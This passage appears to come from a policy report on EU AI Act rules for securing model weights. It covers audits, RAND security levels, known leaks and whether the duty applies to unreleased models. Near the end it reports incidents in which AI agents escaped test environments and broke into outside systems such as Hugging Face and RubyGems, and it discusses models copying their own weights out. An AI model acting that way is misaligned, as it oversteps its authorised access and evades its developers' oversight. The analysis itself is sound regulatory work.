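The general duty to justify departures from Appendix 4 does not fill this gap. The condition about internal expertise is part of the objective, so a company that considers its own staff good enough has not departed from the appendix. The AI Office can still ask how the company reached that conclusion.

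The drafters may have had reasons for treating model testing and security differently. Testing models for dangerous abilities is a young field in which a second opinion adds a lot, whereas large technology companies have employed security experts for decades. A security reviewer also learns things that would help a thief, which is not usually true of someone who tests a model's knowledge of virology. But recital 115 lists theft among the risks, and a company's confidence in its own defences is weak evidence that they work.

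The Code adds some internal checks. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory makes someone, such as its head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board or a similar body that its risk management is adequate, with outside help "as appropriate". The executive who monitors risk management should not also run research or products. At least once a year after a model goes on the market, the company must assess whether it has followed its own Framework and plan how to fix any lapses. These arrangements make it harder for one manager to hide a problem, although everyone involved still works for the company.

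### What developers have published

Anthropic and OpenAI both promise outside audits in their policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) notes that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, the security level it applied to its most capable models at the time, requires audits of the security programme's design and implementation, with the findings going to management. The recommended methods include sampling controls to see whether they work in practice, and broad tests by well-known red-teamers who have done well in competitions. OpenAI's framework calls for regular third-party audits for models with "High" capability, the company's second-highest risk level.

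Anthropic's May 2025 report lists four certifications or attestations: SOC 2 Type 2, CSA STAR Level 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. It also mentions separate outside audits of the first design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls, which produced "important suggestions" for improvement. These audits are the most relevant evidence either company has offered, because the auditors looked at defences built to protect model weights. Anthropic did not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the suggestions concerned minor or serious weaknesses. Its February 2026 Risk Report contains a roughly two-page appendix on the security of model weights and another appendix that Anthropic redacted completely.

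OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the public summary of the framework the company must have under the Code. The summary lists red teaming, penetration tests, vulnerability scans, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification as ways of validating OpenAI's security, and states that the company's security programme covers model weights. OpenAI does not name the outside reviewers, identify the systems they examined or report what they found.

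### What the certificates test

Certificates of this kind exist mainly to reassure business customers that a supplier will look after their data. They are worth having, but they don't establish whether a competent team could steal a model.

| Evidence | What the reviewer examines | What it can show about weights |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | Whether the controls a company has described worked over a period, usually several months | Whether staff followed the access rules, if the report covers the systems that hold weights |
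| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the company has a working process for finding and treating security risks | Little directly, because the company does its own risk assessment |
| CSA STAR Level 2 | Cloud security controls, on top of an ISO 27001 or SOC 2 audit | Whether standard cloud protections are in place, within the same limits |
| ISO 42001 certificate | How the company manages its AI work | Very little |
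| Penetration test or red-teaming | Whether skilled attackers can get in | A direct answer, if the company lets them go after the weights |

The company chooses how much of its business an ISO 27001 certificate covers. Claude Implementation's *What Certifications Anthropic Holds* advises business customers to read the certificate's scope statement and request the document that lists which controls the company left out and why. A certificate that covers a chatbot for businesses may not cover the research computers where a new model is being trained, and those computers may hold the most valuable weights.

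Suppose Tarnwell, the invented company whose temporary encryption keys worked for a week instead of an hour, has a SOC 2 Type II report. The auditor sampled 40 server requests for the weights from the past nine months and confirmed that each server had proved it was running approved software before it received a key. The report is clean and nobody did anything wrong, but the auditor did not test the one-hour limit because Tarnwell had never listed it among its controls.

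None of these certificates specifies an attacker, such as the Code's team of ten with €1 million. A company can hold all four without knowing how long it would withstand that team. Anthropic made a similar point in a 2023 post on model security, where it argued that developers must secure advanced models to levels "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". Ordinary certificates mostly measure those standard practices.

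### Making independent review compulsory

Some people who accept that outside reviewers should do the checking would require developers to use them. Anthropic has moved towards this position. In its proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) writes that "Self-assessment is not enough". It proposes that, within six months of a law taking effect, developers of advanced models would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, question the developer and publish a review stating whether it disagrees with any of the main claims.

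The proposals include several ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", Anthropic's term for developers picking lenient reviewers. Governments could license and rate evaluators, and assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Evaluators would disclose their funding and shareholdings. A common fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer. Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services, describes a similar proposal, a bill under which "Independent Verification Organizations" would regularly audit frontier model developers.

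Anthropic's proposals on weight security, however, are weaker than their slogan suggests. The outside evaluator that developers must use would assess four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could worsen the other three. A separate part on security would require developers to test their own defences regularly, including against insiders, but to tell the government only which categories of problem they found and how far they have fixed them. Government-run tests would come later, as trials. Anthropic wrote mainly for the United States, but an EU law on the same pattern would leave developers to judge whether someone could steal a model, even though outsiders would judge whether it is dangerous.

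Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. Legislators could apply similar rules to developers of systemic-risk models. Without a new law, the experts who update the Code could delete the words about internal expertise, but a company that disliked the change could decline to sign the new version.

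### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard could also specify when a company needs an outside reviewer, but none exists yet for Article 55. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working since 2023 on standards for high-risk AI systems, including one on cybersecurity, but these are meant for Article 15. The Commission's original request did not cover general-purpose models. Delays in that work were one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules, so developers have little reason to expect a standard for model weights soon.

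Such a standard would bring a presumption of conformity, which the Code lacks, although CSET (2025) said otherwise when the Code came out. Signatories can rely on international standards to the extent that they cover the Code's provisions, so a company can cite ISO 27001 as evidence, but an ISO certificate does not prove compliance.

The effect of a harmonised standard on the checking would depend on what it required. If it resembled ISO 27001, a company with tidy records and weak defences would be legally presumed to comply, and the AI Office would find it harder to challenge the company. The presumption would have a much better basis if the standard required independent testers to try regularly to steal the model's weights. Developers' engineers are likely to have a large part in writing the standard, since few other people know the subject well.

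### Who pays the reviewer

A company that hires its reviewer also sets the scope, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the reviewer again the next year. The scope is the easiest of these to abuse. A company may ask the testers to leave its research computers alone because an attack could interrupt a training run worth millions. Even if that reason is genuine, the computers that matter most go untested.

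Supporters of hired reviewers can reply that companies have long hired the auditors who check their accounts, under rules that limit the harm from this conflict of interest. Security testers have an incentive that accountants lack, since a tester who finds nothing looks unskilled. There is also some evidence from AI. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and METR published its assessment as *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). For a different report, about the risk from AI that automates research, METR had access to unpublished material. METR's published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case.

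These reviews show that an outsider who depends on a developer's cooperation can still disagree with it openly. They are weaker evidence that security testers could do the same, because METR is a nonprofit whose reputation rests on its independence, and it was judging written arguments about a model's behaviour. A commercial firm hired to test a data centre's security by breaking in normally signs a contract that forbids it to disclose that it succeeded.

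### Too few reviewers

Anthropic concedes that no mature system of independent model evaluators exists yet. The position in security is a little different. Plenty of firms can audit a company for an ISO certificate, but far fewer could spend months simulating a well-funded criminal group's attack on a data centre full of specialised chips, and developers and governments compete to hire the same people. Compulsory audits could make the shortage worse at first, though steady demand would also give firms a reason to train more testers. Anthropic proposes combining compulsory audits with public funding, published standards for evaluators and, eventually, a government body that could do the work itself.

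Reviewers can also create risks. A firm that tests three developers knows the weak points of all three, which makes it a target for attackers. Anthropic would therefore require anyone with privileged access to a model to protect it accordingly. Mistakes are another risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents, reported by the company in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment had let the models reach the internet. Those tests measured what the models could do, and the company did not report any theft of weights. A mistake in a security test could be worse, because the testers would be working on the defences themselves.

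### Findings that stay private

Reviewers' reports rarely reach the public. CSET criticised the Code for requiring so little publication, because this limits outside scrutiny. Company bodies that could demand more scrutiny may not do so. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to keep Anthropic to its public mission, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but has not asked for one.

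The AI Office is better placed than the public to see outside security reviews, because Model Reports must include any that are available, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. But a developer helps write those obligations when it hires the reviewer. It could also argue that the requirement covers only reviews carried out "pursuant to Appendix 4.5", which would exclude a review it commissioned without needing one. That reading is strained, because the Code calls for signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose. In any case, the AI Office could demand the reviewer's report through a formal request for information.

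Developers have a good reason not to publish everything, since a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Without helping attackers much, they could still disclose who did the review, when, which systems it covered, whether the testers tried to steal the model's weights, and how many serious problems remain open. A developer that wants the AI Office to trust its reviewers could also write into the contract, before the work starts, that the AI Office may read the full report.

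## How strong the protection has to be

Anyone testing a developer's defences, whether a hired firm or a government inspector, first needs to know which attackers those defences should stop. The Act does not define "adequate" protection, and the Code lets each signatory specify those attackers in its own Security Goal. The Code covers foreign intelligence services only as "other expected threat actors".

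The disagreement is mostly about those intelligence services. A company can defend itself against criminals with existing products and methods. Stopping a determined state costs much more, slows down the company's own researchers, and may be beyond any developer today. But states are most likely to want the models whose theft would do the most harm.

### RAND's five levels

Most people who debate how strong the protection has to be use a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) describes 38 ways to steal a developer's weights and sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they have. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, should protect against attackers of the matching class.

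| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources RAND assumes for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help |
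| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Money is only part of the difference between SL3 and SL4. A state can also give its hackers legal cover, intercept communications and use spies, advantages that a criminal gang cannot easily buy. Tarnwell, the invented company, plans for gangs with about €5 million, half of RAND's figure for SL4, so it aims somewhat above SL3. But its plans don't account for a state's other advantages.

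A company reaches SL3 if its defences would probably stop an SL3 attacker, however it has built them. RAND also suggested measures for each level, and several of its main recommendations reappear in the Code's Appendix 4, including hardened interfaces, fewer people with access to the weights, and confidential computing. But a company can't prove that it has reached a level by showing that it has taken the suggested measures, because an attacker could still get in through one forgotten server.

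### Whether anyone can reach SL4 or SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Later work has moved towards specifying what SL5 would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposed standard, defines the level as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions, whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. It calls for security standards that are written for AI data centres, keep researchers productive and can change with the technology. A first version of the standard is progress, but a data centre that meets it would be much better evidence that SL5 is achievable.

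SL4 is closer, but METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, written in 2025 to show developers what a framework under the Code might look like, states that measures for SL4 and above "have not yet been developed" beyond RAND's outline. The fictional developer in METR's example must reach SL3 before it develops a model that could give a non-expert serious help with a chemical or biological weapon, or carry out cyberattacks on the scale of a state. It must reach SL4 or higher before it develops a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, because METR worries that a state could steal such a model and use it to build more dangerous ones. A developer that adopted both statements literally could not build that model until somebody had worked out how to protect it.

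The higher levels are hard to reach because researchers want to open the weights, change them and run new experiments within the hour. A company that sells access to its model also needs copies on thousands of machines that answer requests from the internet. Defences against a state would require slow approvals or isolated networks for some of this work, and a company that accepted the delay when its rivals did not would fall behind them.

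### How the named level left the Code

At first, the Code's drafters set a level of protection instead of letting each company choose. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, would have committed signatories to protecting their models against highly motivated and well-resourced non-state attackers, including insiders, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". It encouraged them to go to SL4 or above if they expected states to try to steal their weights. The drafters said they had named a level because earlier feedback had asked for more concrete measures, and that they expected feedback on it.

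The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), published in March after 336 submissions on the previous draft, kept the minimum level of protection at "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". It required state-of-the-art measures and now included AI systems among the insiders those measures should stop. Signatories would also have committed to reaching higher goals, such as SL4 and SL5, under conditions set out in a separate document.

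The final Code of July 2025 sets no RAND security level. Measure 7.3 mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance a company can compare its defences with. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025), the experts also dropped a commitment to "advance research on and implement more stringent security mitigations" in line with SL4.

The final Code keeps a similar minimum, though it doesn't mention SL3. Companies must plan for insiders and for an outside team of ten professionals with several months and €1 million, which is RAND's SL3 attacker with the budget in euros instead of dollars. A company that plans only for these required attackers is therefore aiming at roughly what SL3 was meant to achieve. The final text drops the commitment to go further, which now depends on what each company "expects".

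The final Code also narrowed what developers must protect. The second draft covered the weights and "associated assets" such as unreleased algorithmic insights, and the third added training data and training code. Appendix 4 of the final Code is almost entirely about weights. The experts also removed the second draft's rule that weights must be stored on dedicated devices that hold only equally sensitive material. In other places, the European Commission's final text is stricter than the second draft. It calls for checks on who can access the weights at least every six months, where the draft called for them "on a regular basis", and it adds sandboxes to prevent models from copying themselves out of the developer's systems.

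### Who wanted the change

Companies' complaints on record about the drafts mostly concern the amount of detail. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the rules on stored weights "overly prescriptive". It asked for measures based on risk and results, with technical standards such as ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53 to fill in the details. The second draft already referred to both standards. A security level is also results-based, since it lets the company choose its methods, so this objection does not easily apply to SL3.

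*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, also unsigned and from the same register, asked the drafters to merge several overlapping commitments, including the one on security. It objected at length to compulsory outside assessments and reports on near misses, but did not mention RAND. The German internet industry association eco argued that the Code must not contain requirements that go beyond the Act. That objection could apply to SL3, because Article 55 does not mention a security level. A drafter worried about a legal challenge might well prefer to describe an attacker than to write an American institute's scale into a European code.

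The experts gave only a general explanation. Their statement, reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, mentions difficult trade-offs and legal constraints in the chapter as a whole. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups still found the Code too restrictive, while safety advocates thought the drafters had given in to the companies. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, said that providers had "obtained important concessions". None of them connected these remarks to the security level. Lobbying may have led to the removal of SL3, but legal caution or a wish for a shorter text would explain the change equally well.

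### What developers have said they defend against

The biggest developers published their own security aims before the Code took effect, in policies they revise often. The table shows the aims in documents from 2025.

| Developer and document | Attackers the developer planned for | States |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard (May 2025) | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders | Included only if they used broad, untargeted methods |
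| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | RAND SL2 for most dangerous abilities, SL3 for models that speed up AI research | Only for models that could automate AI research, at SL4 |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Not named at that level |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No class of attacker named; the framework lists types of control | Not named |
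| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | A motivated non-state attacker | Not included |

Most of these aims are close to SL3. Google DeepMind aimed lower for most abilities. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, its framework set only SL2, which should stop a skilled individual with $10,000. Google has since signed the Code, which requires protection against far stronger attackers, so it can no longer rely on that aim in its Security Goal. Its actual defences may have been better than its framework's minimum, because a company of that size has other reasons to keep criminals out.

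Companies have generally promised stronger security as their models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared early policies from three developers and found that each committed to securing model weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves. These promises are useful only if the company strengthens its defences before the dangerous model exists, and the hardest part of that work can take years.

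Anthropic was the most explicit about which attackers its security measures did not cover. It described its ASL-3 measures, which included requiring two people to approve certain sensitive actions to make theft harder for a single insider, as protection against non-state attackers. It excluded states that specifically target the company, because it expected further testing to show that its models would add little to the harm those states could already do. An intelligence service with its own biologists, for example, does not need a chatbot to explain laboratory methods.

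That argument is reasonable for some models and risks. It is weaker for a model that is very good at hacking, because even a capable service has a limited number of experts but could run many copies of the model at once. The argument also assumes that the stolen copy stays with the state that took it, but an employee of the service could sell it, an allied militia could receive a copy, or a second thief could steal it.

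Developers can also argue that the law shouldn't demand the impossible. If SL5 is out of reach, requiring them to stop every state from stealing a model would in practice ban the most advanced models. But under Commitment 4 of the Code, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if the remaining risks are acceptable, and a risk does not become acceptable because it is expensive to reduce. A company that cannot stop a state should therefore have to explain why the theft would be tolerable, or hold the model back.

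### Known thefts and leaks

Most publicly known thefts and leaks of AI models have been simple. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells text and image generation, and its image model was soon circulating on file-sharing networks. In early March 2023 somebody posted a download link for LLaMA, a language model that Meta had been sharing with approved researchers for about a week. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of an older Mistral model.

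None of these models was close to the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Meta trained the largest LLaMA with roughly 5 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the threshold. The cases still show how weights can leak. In two of the three, the developer had deliberately given the weights to outsiders, and one recipient passed them on. A stricter list of recipients might have prevented the LLaMA leak, but no defence inside Meta's data centres would have.

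In two other cases, people took valuable information other than model weights. A hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and copied details of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from the New York Times. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres. Prosecutors had charged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year while still working there.

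Someone can also misuse a restricted model without stealing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos, its restricted model with hacking capabilities, through an outside vendor's systems. Such access is less serious than theft because the developer can cut it off. But a partner with legitimate access can be easier to attack than the developer, and the LLaMA and miqu leaks came from the same weakness.

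These cases don't show that states have left developers alone. The public heard about the leaked models because the people who had them published them. An intelligence service would want to use a stolen model secretly, and would benefit if the developer didn't know about the theft. A developer that did notice would have commercial reasons to say little. We would therefore expect little or no public reporting whether states have stolen several leading models or none, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence either way.

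The known cases give some support to checking the basics first. None of the three weight leaks required a €1 million team or a new kind of attack, so a regulator could reasonably start by asking who outside the company holds a copy of the weights. But these cases can't show that SL3 is enough, because they include only thieves who were careless, wanted attention or got caught.

The AI Office should eventually have a better record of thefts than the public does, because signatories must report them to it. But developers are likely to miss the most skilled thefts.

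### The exemption for models weaker than an open one

The Code exempts models that are less capable than a downloadable one. The second draft had no such exemption, and its Commitment 12 applied to every copy of every unreleased systemic-risk model.

A thief gains little from a model that is worse than a free one, and guarding it takes scarce security specialists away from newer models. The exemption also means that smaller developers, whose models are more likely to trail the best open ones, do not need defences designed for the leading companies.

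The argument fails when a model that is weaker overall is stronger in one dangerous field, and safety work could easily produce such a case. Suppose a company removes texts on dangerous viruses from a model's training data before publishing the weights, as the Code suggests. The open model is then excellent at mathematics and programming but poor at virology. Tarnwell has an older model that scores lower overall but whose training data included such texts. If Tarnwell compares averages, its older model is exempt, and a thief could steal the knowledge that the other company deliberately left out.

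Signatories use the test in Appendix 2 to judge whether one model is as safe as another. The test could catch such a case because they apply it separately to each systemic risk. It also requires more than benchmark scores. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause harm, or know of any other difference, for example in architecture or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. It must also leave a safety margin for what it does not know about the comparison model.

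If the AI Office read the exemption in the same way, Tarnwell's old model would fail the test for biological risk and keep its protection. This reading fits the Code's rule on interpretation, but a company could object that the experts wrote a risk-by-risk comparison in the appendix and chose simpler words for the exemption. The experts may also have simply shortened the text in a hurry. One sentence of guidance would remove the doubt.

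Even a comparison by risk would miss some reasons to protect a weaker model. An attacker with the weights of a company's old model can search indefinitely for prompts that bypass its safeguards, and some of these may also work on the company's newer models. The weights may also reveal design choices that the company still uses. These dangers are smaller than those from the theft of a leading model, and they justify basic security better than they justify everything in Appendix 4, but the exemption removes the basic measures too.

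The exemption could also soon apply to many models. If open models catch up with today's leading ones within 9 to 12 months, as ENISA expects, Commitment 6 will cover most models for only about their first year. After that, only the Act's own duty will apply, and what it requires is disputed.

### What would settle the meaning of "adequate"

The Code's definitions give limited help in deciding how strong protection has to be. Under its recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. But the European Commission's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods accepted among providers of systemic-risk models as the best at the time. If all of them leave state attackers out of their plans, a company that does the same can claim to follow best practice. The AI Office would need a source outside the industry to dispute that claim.

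A court could decide how strong the protection has to be, and the EU's Court of Justice has already interpreted similar words in the GDPR. That law requires organisations to protect personal data with "appropriate" security. After hackers published data about millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court ruled in December 2023, in case C-340/21, that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inappropriate. Judges have to examine whether the specific measures suited the specific risks, and the organisation that held the data has to show that they did.

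If the Court took the same approach to Article 55, the theft of Tarnwell's weights would not automatically put the company in breach. The judges would ask whether its defences suited a model of that kind, and so whether it should have expected a state to attack. The burden of proof might differ, since the Commission would have to prove an infringement before it could fine a provider. A ruling would come years after the theft, when the model was obsolete, but its reasoning about which attackers a developer must expect could stay relevant for much longer.

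A harmonised standard could settle how strong the protection has to be for all developers at once. At the third-draft stage, the Code's drafters described it as a possible "bridge" to such a standard. The standard could set a level for each class of model, in RAND's terms or its own, and say how a company should test whether it has reached that level. That would give developers the certainty they asked for in 2025. But this route would be slow, because no standard for Article 55 is in sight and each revision would have to go through the standards bodies again.

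Guidance from the AI Office would be quicker. Signatories have already agreed to read the Code in line with such guidance, and the AI Office could update the guidance whenever models or attackers changed. The office could specify, for example, that a company must plan for state attackers once its model reaches the top tier for hacking or biological weapons, and that the exemption for weaker models applies separately to each risk. But guidance does not bind the Court, so a company fined for ignoring it could still argue that the AI Office had demanded more than Article 55 requires.

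## Whether the duty covers models that have not been released

Article 55 applies to companies that place a model on the EU market. A company may keep a finished model on its servers for months before that, or may never release it, and people disagree about whether the Act requires companies to protect the weights of unreleased models.

### Why the time before release matters

A model's weights are worth stealing as soon as training succeeds, because a thief can use them while the developer is still testing the model and deciding whether to sell it. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, according to the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). The commentary also cites METR's finding from early 2026 that developers' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. According to *Risk Reporting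 for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities, was available internally for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

Before release, a model may be better than any model a thief could pay to use. It may also be harder to protect than a finished product, because researchers open its weights every day to change them and test the results.

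Developers never release some models, but use them internally to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that public scrutiny, which often pushes companies to fix visible problems in their products, does not reach these internal uses. Theft is also harder for outsiders to spot, because they might recognise a copy of a model they already use but would not recognise a copy of one they had never seen.

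In this section, an unreleased model is one its developer has not placed on the EU market, including a model on sale only in the United States. The Code of Practice uses "unreleased" more broadly, for any weights the developer has not published.

### The argument that the duty starts with release

Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Act also defines a provider as a company that develops a model and places it on the market. In Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), the legal commentator Zhang Ying reads these definitions together with the definition of placing on the market and concludes that the duties on documentation, evaluation, incident reports and cybersecurity apply only once a model is on the market. Zhang concedes that there is substantial room for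 interpretation.

Article 2, on the Act's scope, supports the same conclusion. It covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, including for their own use. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. Under recital 97, the duties for these models should apply once the models are on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before release, except testing in real-world conditions. A test that the developer meant to keep inside a simulation but that escaped does not fit that exception well.

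Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the AI Act as "product legislation" in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Product laws usually do not cover prototypes because a dangerous prototype in a laboratory mostly endangers the people who work there. This reasoning does not work well for model weights, because someone who copies the weights of an unreleased model can run it outside the laboratory as often as their hardware allows.

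### The argument that the duty starts with training

Under recital 115, providers should protect the model "along the entire model lifecycle", though only "if appropriate". According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models define that lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, and continuing through all later development, deployment and use. The Commission told Soares in September 2026 that the obligations for advanced models apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

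Other parts of the Act fit this reading. The duty to notify the Commission that a model will cross the computing threshold can arise before training ends. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate a model, particularly before its first release. It would be odd to require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release but not to secure the weights during that testing.

The two recitals can be reconciled if recital 97 determines which models the Act covers and recital 115 determines how long a covered model needs protection. The duty would then cover the whole life of any model that reaches the EU market, including the months before release, but would not cover models that never reach it. The weak point of this reading is recital 97's statement that the duties apply "once" a model is on the market, which more naturally describes when they start than which models they cover.

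The Code does not settle whether the duty covers unreleased models. Signatories promise to protect models during development, and Appendix 4 has a part on unreleased parameters, but that part also covers models already on sale, so its title is weak evidence. The Code also relies on the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, so the exclusion of research models arguably applies to the Code too. And because the Code is voluntary, it cannot extend the law.

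The Commission's guidelines may extend the duty to some unreleased models, because they treat all later development of a model as part of one lifecycle. If a company takes a model it already sells and trains it further for its own researchers, the new version seems to belong to the same lifecycle, so the company would have to protect it too. Zhang notes that developers nearly always build frontier models by improving existing ones. If so, the Commission can argue that the duty already covers many internal versions. Coverage is least certain for a new pre-training run that has not yet produced anything for sale.

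### Models that only the company's staff use

Pistillo sets out an argument that could extend the duty to such a model too. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for "own use in the Union". Employees rarely work with a model's weights directly and instead use a system built around the model, such as a coding assistant that can read files and run programs. Under recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model that engineers in Dublin use through such an assistant would therefore be on the EU market before any customer had seen it.

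Recital 97 exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial service might well be essential to it, but one that summarises meetings is not. The Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, presumably meaning processes that recital 97 does not exempt.

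Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A company could claim this exemption for a model used only to help design its successor, but the claim would be difficult if anyone also used the model for sales or legal work. It is also unclear what "in the Union" means when an employee in Dublin uses a model that runs in California.

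Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that any use of a model in the company's own business counts as placing it on the market. The commentary concedes that this would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, so the argument is unlikely to persuade a court.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. On 30 July Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Google reported a similar incident with a Gemini model in September.

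Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express. The officials did not say when, but said the companies would send more information. Euractiv described OpenAI's notice as made under the AI Act. A company may report an incident as a precaution, so the notice doesn't mean OpenAI accepted that the Act covers its research models.

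In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. OpenAI did not report the incident. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the Act. If that is accurate, the Commission already thinks the Act can apply to models in testing, at least for incident reports.

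Although none of these incidents was a theft of the developer's weights, they matter here because Article 55 contains both the duty to report incidents and the duty to protect a model, and both depend on the same definitions. If the Act requires OpenAI to report what an internal research model did, it presumably also requires OpenAI to protect that model's weights.

The incidents are also relevant to one of the threats in the Code, a model copying its own weights to an outside machine. A model that reaches the internet from a closed test environment has passed one of the barriers that should prevent this. It may still be far from getting access to its weights, because the environment where an agent runs commands normally doesn't contain them.

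### The dispute over "legislative gaps"

Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, responded by warning of "legislative gaps", according to The New Indian Express. They objected that the EU had shelved rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable for harm, and argued that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", leaving Europeans "unprotected". Benifei was a lead negotiator of the Act, so his reading of its limits deserves attention, but a court would give much more weight to the text than to his later comments.

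The European Commission rejected the claim. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider lost control of a model and this affected the internal market. He gave cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse as examples.

That answer is narrower than the one the Commission gave Soares, which did not depend on a loss of control. The condition suits an incident like the one at Hugging Face but not a duty to prevent theft, because a company has to secure its weights before anything goes wrong. Perhaps Regnier meant that the duty exists from the start of training but that the Commission would step in before release only after a serious incident. On that reading, the Commission could fine a company after a theft, but it would have little basis for examining a company whose unreleased weights were badly protected and had not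 yet been stolen.

Legal experts are also divided. Andrš argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act and that companies cannot assume otherwise. Gori told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. In an AFP report published by The New Indian Express, Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, said that the Act requires developers to have dealt with safety risks by the time a model reaches the market, and noted that the recent incidents happened during testing. But he also suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping their promises under the Code. That would let the AI Office ask about security during development without first establishing that the Act covers unreleased models.

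Pandit also doubts how much market restrictions can achieve, because a provider can say that it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. The threat of restrictions is weaker still for an unreleased model, since there is nothing on the market to withdraw. The Commission could threaten to restrict the company's other models, but it would need a reason that concerned those models.

### Two thefts at Tarnwell

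Suppose Tarnwell, the invented company, finishes training a new model from scratch in September 2027, and in November a criminal group copies the weights from Tarnwell's servers in California. Tarnwell might then start selling the model in the EU in February 2028, or it might keep the model for its own engineers and never sell it.

| | If the duty starts with release | If the duty starts with training |
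|---|---|---|
| Tarnwell releases the model in February | Weak protection in November is not a breach | Weak protection in November is a breach |
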